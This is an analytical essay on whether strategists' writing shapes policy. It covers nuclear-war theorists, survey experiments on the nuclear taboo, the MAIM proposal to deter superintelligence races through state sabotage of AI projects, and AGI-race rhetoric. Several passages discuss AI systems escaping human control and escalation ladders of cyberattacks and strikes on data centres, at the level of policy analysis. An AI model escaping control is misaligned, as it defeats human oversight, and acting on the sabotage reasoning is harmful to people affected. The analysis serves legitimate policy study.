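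Public writing didn't introduce officials to nuclear war, and private work by the same circle of strategists may have had more effect. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Henry Rowen, by then at the Pentagon, and the White House aide Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for a small surprise attack on Soviet bombers and missiles. Fred Kaplan describes the study in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Kaysen estimated that the attack might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and some of his colleagues were appalled. Kennedy asked detailed questions but did not order it. This is the sort of thinking Kahn's critics feared, but it came from secret analysis and from new intelligence showing how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

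Spending followed a similar pattern. The analysts Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris estimate that the United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. The stockpile kept growing until 1967, largely with warheads from factories built in the 1950s. Shelter spending is a better test of Kahn's influence, because he had specifically asked for shelters. Kennedy won money for fallout shelters in 1961, but the next year Congress granted only a small part of his much larger request. In 1982 Reagan proposed spending more than $4 billion on civil defence, including plans to evacuate cities, and Congress again refused most of it.

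The case that Gray and Payne influenced policy is stronger. According to Arms Control Wonk, their school of thought revived under Reagan, when the Pentagon sought missiles that could quickly destroy protected Soviet targets. Gray was also advising the Pentagon when *Victory is Possible* appeared. *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (Gray 1981) reports on work he had done for the Defense Nuclear Agency since February 1980. In 1982 the press obtained secret Pentagon guidance requiring American forces to be able to "prevail" in a long nuclear war.

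But Presidential Directive 59, which sought some of the same capabilities, had been in preparation for years when Carter signed it in the summer the article came out. His administration had already approved development of the MX, a large missile suited to destroying Soviet silos. In a tribute published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Payne wrote that Gray's ideas had improved American policy on deterrence, defence and arms control. Payne was Gray's co-author, so his tribute is weak evidence that Gray changed policy, though it does show that they meant to influence it. Gray and Payne probably helped officials justify a policy that was already under way.

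### Restraint and protest

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that moral revulsion, as well as convention, has kept governments from using nuclear weapons. She examined American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, where the enemy had no nuclear weapons and fear of retaliation was weaker, especially in Iraq. She found officials who considered nuclear use morally unacceptable or believed world opinion would never forgive it. She credits the taboo partly to protest movements and to governments without nuclear weapons. In *Washington Monthly*, she calls the habit of seeing these weapons as different the most important restraint on their use.

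If she is right, the taboo survived two decades of writing by Kahn and his successors. That counts against the strongest version of the charge but not a weaker one, because a norm can weaken for years before anyone breaks it. Historians also dispute how much of presidents' restraint the taboo explains. Presidents had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons, including a shortage of good targets and the fear that if a bomb failed to win a small war, nuclear weapons would no longer frighten anyone.

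Talk of winning also provoked opposition. A Reagan official told the journalist Robert Scheer that with enough shovels to dig shelters, everybody would survive. Scheer titled his 1982 book *With Enough Shovels* after the remark, which History News Network treats as a summary of the case for victory. A critic reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books dismissed the strategists who supported Reagan's defence policies as "military camp followers". In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand disarmament.

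In an essay reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2023), Gray wrote that opponents such as Jonathan Schell, whose *The Fate of the Earth* described human extinction, and the Catholic bishops had no advice on how to get from the present world to a safer one.

Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeated it together in Geneva in 1985, as did the leaders of the five major nuclear powers in January 2022. There is reason to doubt that the writing defeated itself by provoking protests that converted Reagan. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he first used the sentence two months before the New York rally. His aides also had reason to calm the public while the Pentagon went on planning to prevail. The protesters were responding to new missiles and a large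 military build-up as well as to anything Gray and Payne had written.

Rehearsing a nuclear war could also put officials off fighting one. In 1983 the Pentagon ran a two-week war game called Proud Prophet. *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* quotes an account in which Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who took part, said that every version ended in all-out destruction, however it began. Kahn had argued that people should think such wars through, and the players who did so found no way to win. But they played in secret with real plans, which is a different experience from reading a magazine article.

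### What Americans say they would approve

In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. In 2015, 56 per cent told the Pew Research Center that it had been justified. Approval fell over a period that includes all the writing Kahn's critics objected to, but the earlier figure comes from people who had just lived through the war. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino also objected that such polls never asked people to choose between bombing Japanese civilians and losing many American soldiers in an invasion, which is how Stanford News (2017) describes the choice in 1945.

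An earlier experiment had cast doubt on the taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked a national sample of Americans about destroying an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. About one in five respondents preferred a nuclear strike when nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear weapon had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional one 45 per cent. Those who opposed nuclear use mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies. A person who held a true taboo would not need to weigh such consequences.

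*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) then used a scenario like that of 1945. In July 2015, a YouGov poll asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American warship and that the two countries were at war. Marching on Tehran would kill 20,000 Americans. Bombing an Iranian city instead would kill 100,000 civilians and might end the war. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017) reports that 55.6 per cent preferred the strike when it was nuclear and 67 per cent when it was conventional, so making the weapon nuclear reduced support by only about 11 points.

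About 60 per cent of respondents said they would still approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranians. Sagan told a Harvard audience that approval was also 60 per cent for a strike that would kill 100,000, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). Another version offered a peace deal that would let Iran's supreme leader remain a spiritual figure without political power. War on the Rocks reports that 41.1 per cent accepted the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike.

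Later studies found less support. Charli Carpenter (2025) writes in *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* that when she and Alex Montgomery repeated the survey, approval dropped dramatically after small changes to the question, especially when respondents were first led to think about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. In July 2024 her laboratory asked Americans a similar question, and a majority opposed the nuclear strike. Of those with military training, about half said they would obey an order to launch one against an Iranian city, and more than a third said they would refuse. A year later the share who said they would obey had fallen by 5 percentage points.

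*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the largest recent test, gave versions of the Iran scenario to 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024. The participants came from a paid online panel and were split equally between Democrats and Republicans, so the overall results don't represent the country. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians was 13.8 per cent when the scenario did not mention American deaths, and 50 per cent when the ground war would kill 40,000 American soldiers.

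Half the respondents first considered a bomb that would kill 100,000 people, and the other half considered one that would kill 2 million. Everyone could then choose either bomb or the ground war.

| Share choosing a nuclear strike | Began with the 100,000-death bomb | Began with the 2-million-death bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **One bomb or the ground war** | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| **Both bombs or the ground war** | 32.2% | 40.0% |

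By the second question both groups had the same three options, but those who had begun with 2 million deaths chose a nuclear strike about eight percentage points more often. Most of them now chose the smaller bomb, and one described it as "kind of like a bargain". Kahn's table also put smaller catastrophes beside larger ones, and this result is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing what his critics feared. But the effect depended on the order, since people who had begun with the smaller bomb hardly changed their overall support for a strike when they saw the larger one.

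### Why the surveys can't settle the charge

None of these researchers tested whether reading Kahn changed people's answers, and few respondents had probably read him. No one ran an equivalent of the Iran scenario in 1959, so the recent answers have no baseline. A weak public taboo today might mean that strategists wore down a strong one, or that most Americans never had a strong one. The 1945 poll and the forecast in NSC 68 make the second explanation more likely.

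Individual temperament also seems to matter a good deal. In the 2026 study, Democrats who endorsed at most one of eight attitudes that the researchers treated as punitive, such as support for the death penalty, preferred the 100,000-death strike about 10 per cent of the time. Democrats who endorsed five or more preferred it 47 per cent of the time, the same as equally punitive Republicans. People probably did not get these attitudes from books on nuclear strategy.

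Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about officials, and a president who has to give the order may feel a restraint that someone answering a questionnaire does not. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the usual survey scenarios are fictitious and leave out real political stakes. The essay *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls survey research a theoretically problematic guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons. Carpenter's military respondents are closer to the people who would carry out an order, but they also answered a hypothetical question.

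Researchers could test part of the charge by giving some respondents Kahn's pages on postwar recovery before the Iran question and others something unrelated. That would measure the effect of an hour's reading on ordinary citizens. Kahn's critics worried more about officials who had read and talked this way for years, and Cohn's account of her own experience is still among the best evidence about them.

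## Does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction describe a deterrence regime or try to create one?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, writing partly for officials, as Kahn had. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that rival states would sabotage any country's attempt to dominate the others with superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage could keep countries from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

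### How the threat is supposed to work

The argument starts from AI systems that can do AI research without human help. Hendrycks gave an example on the Lawfare podcast episode *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). A company with about 200 researchers might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. Together they would supply the labour of 10 million people, though they would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

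If the leading state kept control of the AI it built, it could develop weapons that prevented its rivals from retaliating with nuclear arms. If it lost control, the AI would endanger everybody. A rival would fear for its survival in both cases and would rather wreck the project than wait. A government that foresees this has less reason to start such a project.

The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. David Abecassis describes the steps in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They begin with covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the racing state a chance to back down.

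Hendrycks later defended the proposal with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They list the measures meant to keep the regime stable. They say states should tell each other which AI projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, let each other inspect their projects, and avoid hardening those projects against attack in ways that look like a bid for dominance. The original paper also recommends building data centres away from cities, which Hendrycks compared with the idea of sparing cities in nuclear strategy.

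This arrangement would require each state to leave its most valuable projects visible and open to attack. The ABM Treaty rested on similar reasoning about missile defence. Hendrycks told Lawfare that American AI companies shouldn't try to make themselves impenetrable to foreign spies, because the attempt would take years, make the companies less competitive and leave the rivalry less stable.

Under MAD, a state is safe because it can retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM, rivals stop a state's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to prevent Iran from building nuclear weapons. They also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, since it would need to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

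### Already true, or true once states believe it?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers. They also write that the regime is stable only if states "collectively recognize" it, and that each state's readiness to sabotage has to be common knowledge. These statements are compatible if the first is about means and motives and the second is about beliefs. Rivals may already have the means and motive to disable each other's data centres, whether or not any government has thought about it. But the threat of Chinese sabotage can't deter a US president who has never considered it, just as the Soviet Perimeter system couldn't deter leaders who didn't know it existed.

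In the month of publication, Hendrycks, a co-author, came close to saying that the vulnerability existed but mostly wasn't deterring anyone yet. He told Frazier and colleagues that he was "describing where the world might be at later", and that he didn't think China had been considering the idea. He expected that, as AI improved, more decision-makers would take superintelligence seriously and work out for themselves that they couldn't let a rival reach it alone.

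The same interview is the best evidence for why they published when they did. Hendrycks said AI was improving so fast that the subject might become prominent within months, and he wanted "at least something lying around" for people asking what to do. He also wanted an alternative to the previous year's proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else. He thought China was too close behind for that plan to be reliable.

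This shows that he hoped to influence policy and to have a doctrine ready before officials needed one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, published a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt took the comparison with MAD to a general audience. Nobody claims in these statements that publishing the description would make it true. The closest they come is the request for common knowledge, which publication can help produce, but the authors mostly expect governments to create it by talking to each other about red lines.

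Some critics suspect that the paper is ambiguous on purpose. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney wrote that Hendrycks and his co-authors "obfuscate" between predicting MAIM and recommending it. A defender of the proposal, commenting beneath their essay, granted that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter suggested that the prediction concerns the present, in which states can watch and cripple each other's projects and have reasons to do so, and that the recommendation is to preserve this vulnerability as technology changes. That division is sensible. The paper's wording doesn't show that Hendrycks and his co-authors blurred the line on purpose, since a hurried attempt to both predict and recommend in one paper would explain it equally well.

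MAIM's familiar-sounding name also helps the idea stand out, as Grand Central did for people from New Haven. Hendrycks said he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD, which every official has heard of. But the name led critics to judge MAIM by the conditions that made MAD work. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that this has been unhelpful, because MAD itself survived even though several of its assumptions were strained.

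### Adding sabotage to the game

When a lone racer got 5 in the hold-back-or-race game, each government did better by racing whatever the other did, so no publication could make joint restraint last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a table with the same payoff structure to show how advocates of racing see the contest between states. They think the advocates have misjudged the payoffs, because racing raises the risks of preventive war and of losing control of AI, even for the winner, and the prize may be smaller than it looks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use sabotage to lower the lone racer's payoff.

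Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and suppose a racer whose project fails gets nothing. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − s) on average. Against a rival who holds back, holding back is worth 4, so it is the better choice when

5(1 − s) < 4, that is, when s > 0.2.

Above that point, joint restraint is an equilibrium, but so is joint racing. The value of s determines how confident each government must be that the other will hold back.

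| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Average payoff for racing alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 4.5 | No confidence is enough |
| **0.3** | 3.5 | More than 80% |
| **0.4** | 3 | More than 67% |
| **0.6** | 2 | More than 50% |

At 0.4, a text could again tip two hesitant governments into restraint. On these numbers, shared belief produces the restraint that sabotage makes possible, so MAIM could be partly a description of what states can do to each other and partly an attempt to get them to expect it.

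This assumes that a government facing a lone racer would carry out the sabotage. If it does nothing, it gets 0. If successful sabotage would bring it back to 4 and s is 0.4, attempting sabotage is worth 1.6 on average. If the racer's likely retaliation would lower the government's payoff by more than 1.6, the government does better to leave the project alone, and a racer who knows that gets the full 5. Publishing a doctrine doesn't change the harm from retaliation, so it can't make the threat of sabotage believable in that case.

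When sabotage is reliable and has little downside for the saboteur, deterrence hardly depends on governments having read the doctrine. If s is 0.8 and sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1, a government that holds back alone gets 2.2 after sabotaging its rival, while one that races alone gets only 1. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, provided both governments understand their own situation.

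In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised an objection that changes one of these numbers. They argued that a state loses its project whether it halts to avoid sabotage or races and is sabotaged, so it may as well race. In the game, a racer whose project fails then gets 4, the same as if it had held back. Racing alone is worth 5(1 − s) + 4s, or 5 − s, which beats 4 unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If failure leaves the racer with 3, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time to deter racing.

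The threat therefore deters a state from racing only if it would leave the racer clearly worse off than restraint would. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would, since a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and doing so would confirm its hostile intentions and let its rivals justify harsher steps. They also argue, by a lower standard than deterrence, that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless, because sabotage would slow it down and steer it towards less risky methods.

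### How likely is the descriptive claim?

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later separated the prediction from the recommendation more carefully than the paper had. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, though he notes that Russia might have a stronger motive because it can't compete in AI. He breaks the prediction into three steps. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, which he thinks about 70 per cent likely. Given that, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent). Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplied together, these give

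0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Raising the probability of every step by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering it by ten would give 15 per cent. The figure also covers any slowdown of six months or more. Delaney treats whether the arrangement would last for years as a separate question, which he thinks depends on whether each side could verify the other's compliance.

The steps are less independent than the multiplication implies. He points out that China is less likely to attempt sabotage if it expects the United States to fight back. And if American leaders are sure that China would attempt sabotage and that the United States would back down, they may decide not to race, or at least not visibly.

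China's expectation is the step that writing could most plausibly change. Moving it from 70 to 90 per cent would raise the total from 25 to about 32 per cent. Delaney's list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes making China more aware of the risks of racing and more concerned about them. Few passages in this literature state so plainly the hope that advocates could help create the regime by changing what a rival believes.

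He is more doubtful about the recommendation. Whether it is wise depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, whether researchers could make superintelligence safe without the extra time, and how much one would mind China sharing power in the future. Reasonable people disagree about all three, and he doesn't take a position on them.

### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney object that AI development has no event as recognisable as a nuclear strike, so a state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, adds that a red line is useful only if nobody can reach the forbidden outcome without crossing it and the other side can see the crossing in time.

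Hendrycks suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors without people. Abecassis thinks this is about the last point at which a rival could react, and that the process might sometimes run too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence. If that proved too short, they write, states that had agreed to inspections could commit to earlier red lines.

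Schelling's nuclear line had the advantage of lying at zero. Fully automated research also stands out, but it lies at the other end of the scale, so a state whose AI systems did nine-tenths of its research would still be within the limit and could quickly go past it. A limit of half would be safer, but much harder for two governments to settle on without an agreement. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor that, but this would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

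Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Courts work with imprecise words like "reasonable". But the grid may be safe for reasons other than the threat, just as Iraq may have had other reasons for not using chemical weapons in 1991. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks himself attributed Chinese restraint to the two economies' dependence on each other and to the threat of American retaliation, which MAIM is supposed to work without.

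Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument on this point is that states can gradually clarify a vague line by talking and, if that fails, by minor sabotage that shows a rival it has gone too far. But the rival has to know who carried out the sabotage to get that message. Hendrycks and Khoja say elsewhere that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution because the risk of sabotage deters no matter who is behind it. Anonymous sabotage might well make a project less attractive, but it would leave the rival guessing whether it had crossed another state's line or had a hardware fault.

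### Can a rival see what it would have to stop?

Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that states can't reliably observe rivals' AI progress, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published by AI Frontiers. (Hendrycks edits the publication, and his center funds it.) Arnold argues that spies can measure chips, computing power and data centres, but these don't reveal advances in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model developed with far fewer resources than comparable American ones, and senior American officials professed surprise. Progress may also come in bursts, and in many laboratories at once. Spying can raise tensions, because an agent watching a rival's project could also be stealing from it.

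A government may miss a rival's breakthrough and end up at the rival's mercy, or attack over a breakthrough that never happened. Arnold imagines Washington mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips, bought for a national cloud computing service, for evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is on the brink of AI dominance. Intelligence services detect this nine times in ten, but they also raise a false alarm in one in ten of the years when the rival isn't close. Each year, the chance of a true alarm is then 4.5 per cent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 per cent, so about two alarms in three are false. Even intelligence that seems excellent by ordinary standards would therefore give a government poor grounds for bombing.

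Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without their doctrine. They also think AI projects are fairly easy to observe at present, because frontier projects need enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, and most AI companies protect their information badly. They propose starting with espionage and adding inspections later.

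Abecassis argues that this plan is circular. In the original paper, states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Good enough espionage might solve this. Otherwise, he suggests, states would have to threaten other assets to gain access, which a rival would resist as blackmail.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, point to a narrower condition. Security in AI projects has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to observe and interfere with the projects. They think projects are probably highly visible and vulnerable while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but may not stay that way. If they are right, MAIM describes the mid-2020s better than it will describe a period when developers need fewer chips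 or have spread them out, and the proposal that states should keep their projects exposed is an attempt to keep the description accurate.

### Would anyone dare?

The 2018 American nuclear posture review said that the United States might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney cite this as a reason to doubt that China would sabotage an American AI project, since Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same threat as proof that vague deterrence works. If it does, the threat also protects American data centres, at least against attacks that would damage power supplies. The two sides can't both be right about how China reads the warning, and using it to defend ambiguity weakens the case that China would carry out sabotage.

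Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project for long. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games he had attended, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt development in any game. He admits that a few games played by people who already knew the scenario are weak evidence about governments, but the results are consistent with the low chance of success that Stuxnet suggests.

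In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja see fewer and more vulnerable targets, because frontier projects depend on a handful of huge sites and on a fragile supply chain for advanced chips that a powerful state could block for months or years. They also say that protecting all of this would take so much time and money that a country racing ahead would fall behind. The two sides disagree partly because Mazarr has in mind an attack that ends a national AI effort, while Hendrycks and Khoja would often settle for a delay.

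Deterrence requires the will to act as well as the means. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Americans might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney add that most governments see training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt as governments grasp what superintelligence could do, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Strategists could help make that forecast come true.

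### A balance of terror over ambiguous signs

The critics at RAND thought the greatest danger was that both governments would take the threat seriously. Each would study the other's AI projects with near paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats from the earlier commentary. Arnold gives a similar warning in an essay for AI Frontiers. If each side believes the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first and knows that the other does too.

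Mazarr traces this to a difference in timing between MAD and MAIM. The superpowers didn't have to act quickly on an uncertain warning, but under MAIM a government that waits for better information may lose its chance to act. Wildeford and Delaney make the related point that a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone launches it, whereas an advanced AI might escape human control while its owner is still deciding.

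Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM's critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that without an escalation ladder, agreed red lines and inspections, some might go straight to war. Russia, they suggest, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' models. They argue that clear expectations would make the impulse to sabotage or attack less dangerous.

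This is a good answer if governments already lean towards sabotage. If they don't, a widely believed text saying that they do could lead them to plan for it, as in Merton's example of two nations arming because each expects war. Mazarr reads reports of official thinking in both countries as showing that neither yet expects a sudden loss of power. On that reading, the descriptive claim is premature, and the first effect of believing it would be fear. The stabilising measures would come later, if at all, because they require the two governments to cooperate, whereas either can start preparing sabotage alone. So far, most people known to have taken up MAIM are analysts. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, for example, extends it into a regime among several states.

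### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would replace the threat of attacking each other's AI projects with a formal, public commitment not to do so. The United States would make this official doctrine, be open about its posture and show restraint in using new AI capabilities. It would also watch foreign projects closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all strengthen its own defences, from cybersecurity to disaster recovery. It would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed.

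He can recommend this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances. Scientists would still have to test discoveries, and factories would still have to make things, so no single moment would give one country power over the rest. He thinks a lone racer in the game gets well under 5. If it gets 3, joint restraint is already an equilibrium without sabotage, and public promises could give each side enough confidence to hold back. If Hendrycks is right about the recursion and the figure is 5, only the threat of sabotage makes restraint worthwhile, and a promise not to sabotage removes that threat.

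*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. It proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI sector able to withstand disruption, without slowing American progress. Mueller also worked on the original RAND critique.

Mazarr's doctrine depends on what its readers believe as much as MAIM does. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough on their own, and that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. The Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, for example, did little to reassure NATO. A promise not to attack data centres would be easier to believe if attacking them were pointless, so Mazarr relies mainly on defences.

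Mazarr thinks hardened and hidden data centres remove a rival's temptation to strike, but a government that had adopted MAIM would see them very differently. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state which hardens its projects and refuses inspections after its rivals have begun to escalate would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. If Washington followed Mazarr's advice while Beijing took its expectations from Hendrycks, each American measure meant to calm China could give Beijing a reason for sabotage.

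## Have essays about an AGI race helped to cause one?

Two of the three men who proposed MAIM had earlier urged the United States to win an AI race. In 2021 Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel that said China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America had to win "the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of such talk published in spring 2026, describes both episodes. Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM about six weeks after the advertisement, as a way to keep the race from ending in disaster.

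### How a false report of a race can come true

In the hold-back-or-race game, a government holds back if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same. Suppose it puts that chance at 0.75, then lowers it to 0.6 after reading a persuasive essay claiming that the rival is already racing. It now races. The rival sees the new data centres, lowers its own estimate and races too. This makes the essay's claim true, even if it was false when the essay was published.

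Race essays often also claim that whoever builds AGI first will gain lasting dominance. This makes racing while the rival holds back look more valuable, so a government needs more confidence that the rival will hold back before it does the same. A government at 0.75 may then race without having changed its mind about the rival. If the prize looks large enough, no news about the rival can justify holding back, and an official who urges caution seems to be accepting defeat. This second claim may therefore do more to start a race than the first, although it is about the technology and not the other country.

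In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early on that talk of an AI race could be dangerous in itself, as could an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. They also accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announced aim of leading the world in AI. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that talk of an "AI arms race" rested on a mistaken view of the risks and was adding new ones.

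Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since put the point more strongly. According to Transformer, whose writer is one of his co-authors, he calls the idea of a race towards a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the story of a US-China race for global dominance is a fiction in important respects, that it is promoted almost entirely in the West, and that many of its promoters profit from it. According to the quoted passage, the AGI race that does exist is mainly between American companies.

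The word "fiction" matters because, by Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false. Transformer's evidence is that AI+, Beijing's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries. But in 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. So there was already a contest for leadership in AI. The essays may have been wrong to claim that the Chinese state saw AGI as a decisive prize.

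### From *Situational Awareness* to the Genesis Mission

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI would be a decisive strategic technology, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity to beat China. He predicted in a chapter called "The Project" that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

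Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The recommendation strikingly resembles Aschenbrenner's essay, which was so widely read that some commissioners or their staff may well have known it. But the commissioners explained the recommendation in more general terms. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States therefore had to be the first mover. He compared the project with the space race. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that countries which exploit rapid technological change first have often shifted the global balance of power. They could have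 held either view without reading Aschenbrenner. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission also described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology. That claim is about technology in general and doesn't show that Beijing had a programme to reach AGI first.

The phrase "Manhattan Project" doesn't prove a link either, because people had been using it about AGI for years. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

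In November 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he declared that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Someone who had read *Situational Awareness* and then the Commission's recommendation could easily see the order as the next step.

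The order launched a different kind of project, however. It told the Department of Energy to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform for AI-assisted research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order doesn't use the words AGI, superintelligence or China, or name the Commission. Trump also asked his science adviser to look for opportunities to cooperate with other countries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity of American research.

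The Commission had asked Congress for money, which the order could not supply. Trump made the work subject to available appropriations, and Scientific American noted that he set no defined budget, after massive cuts to federal agencies' research grants.

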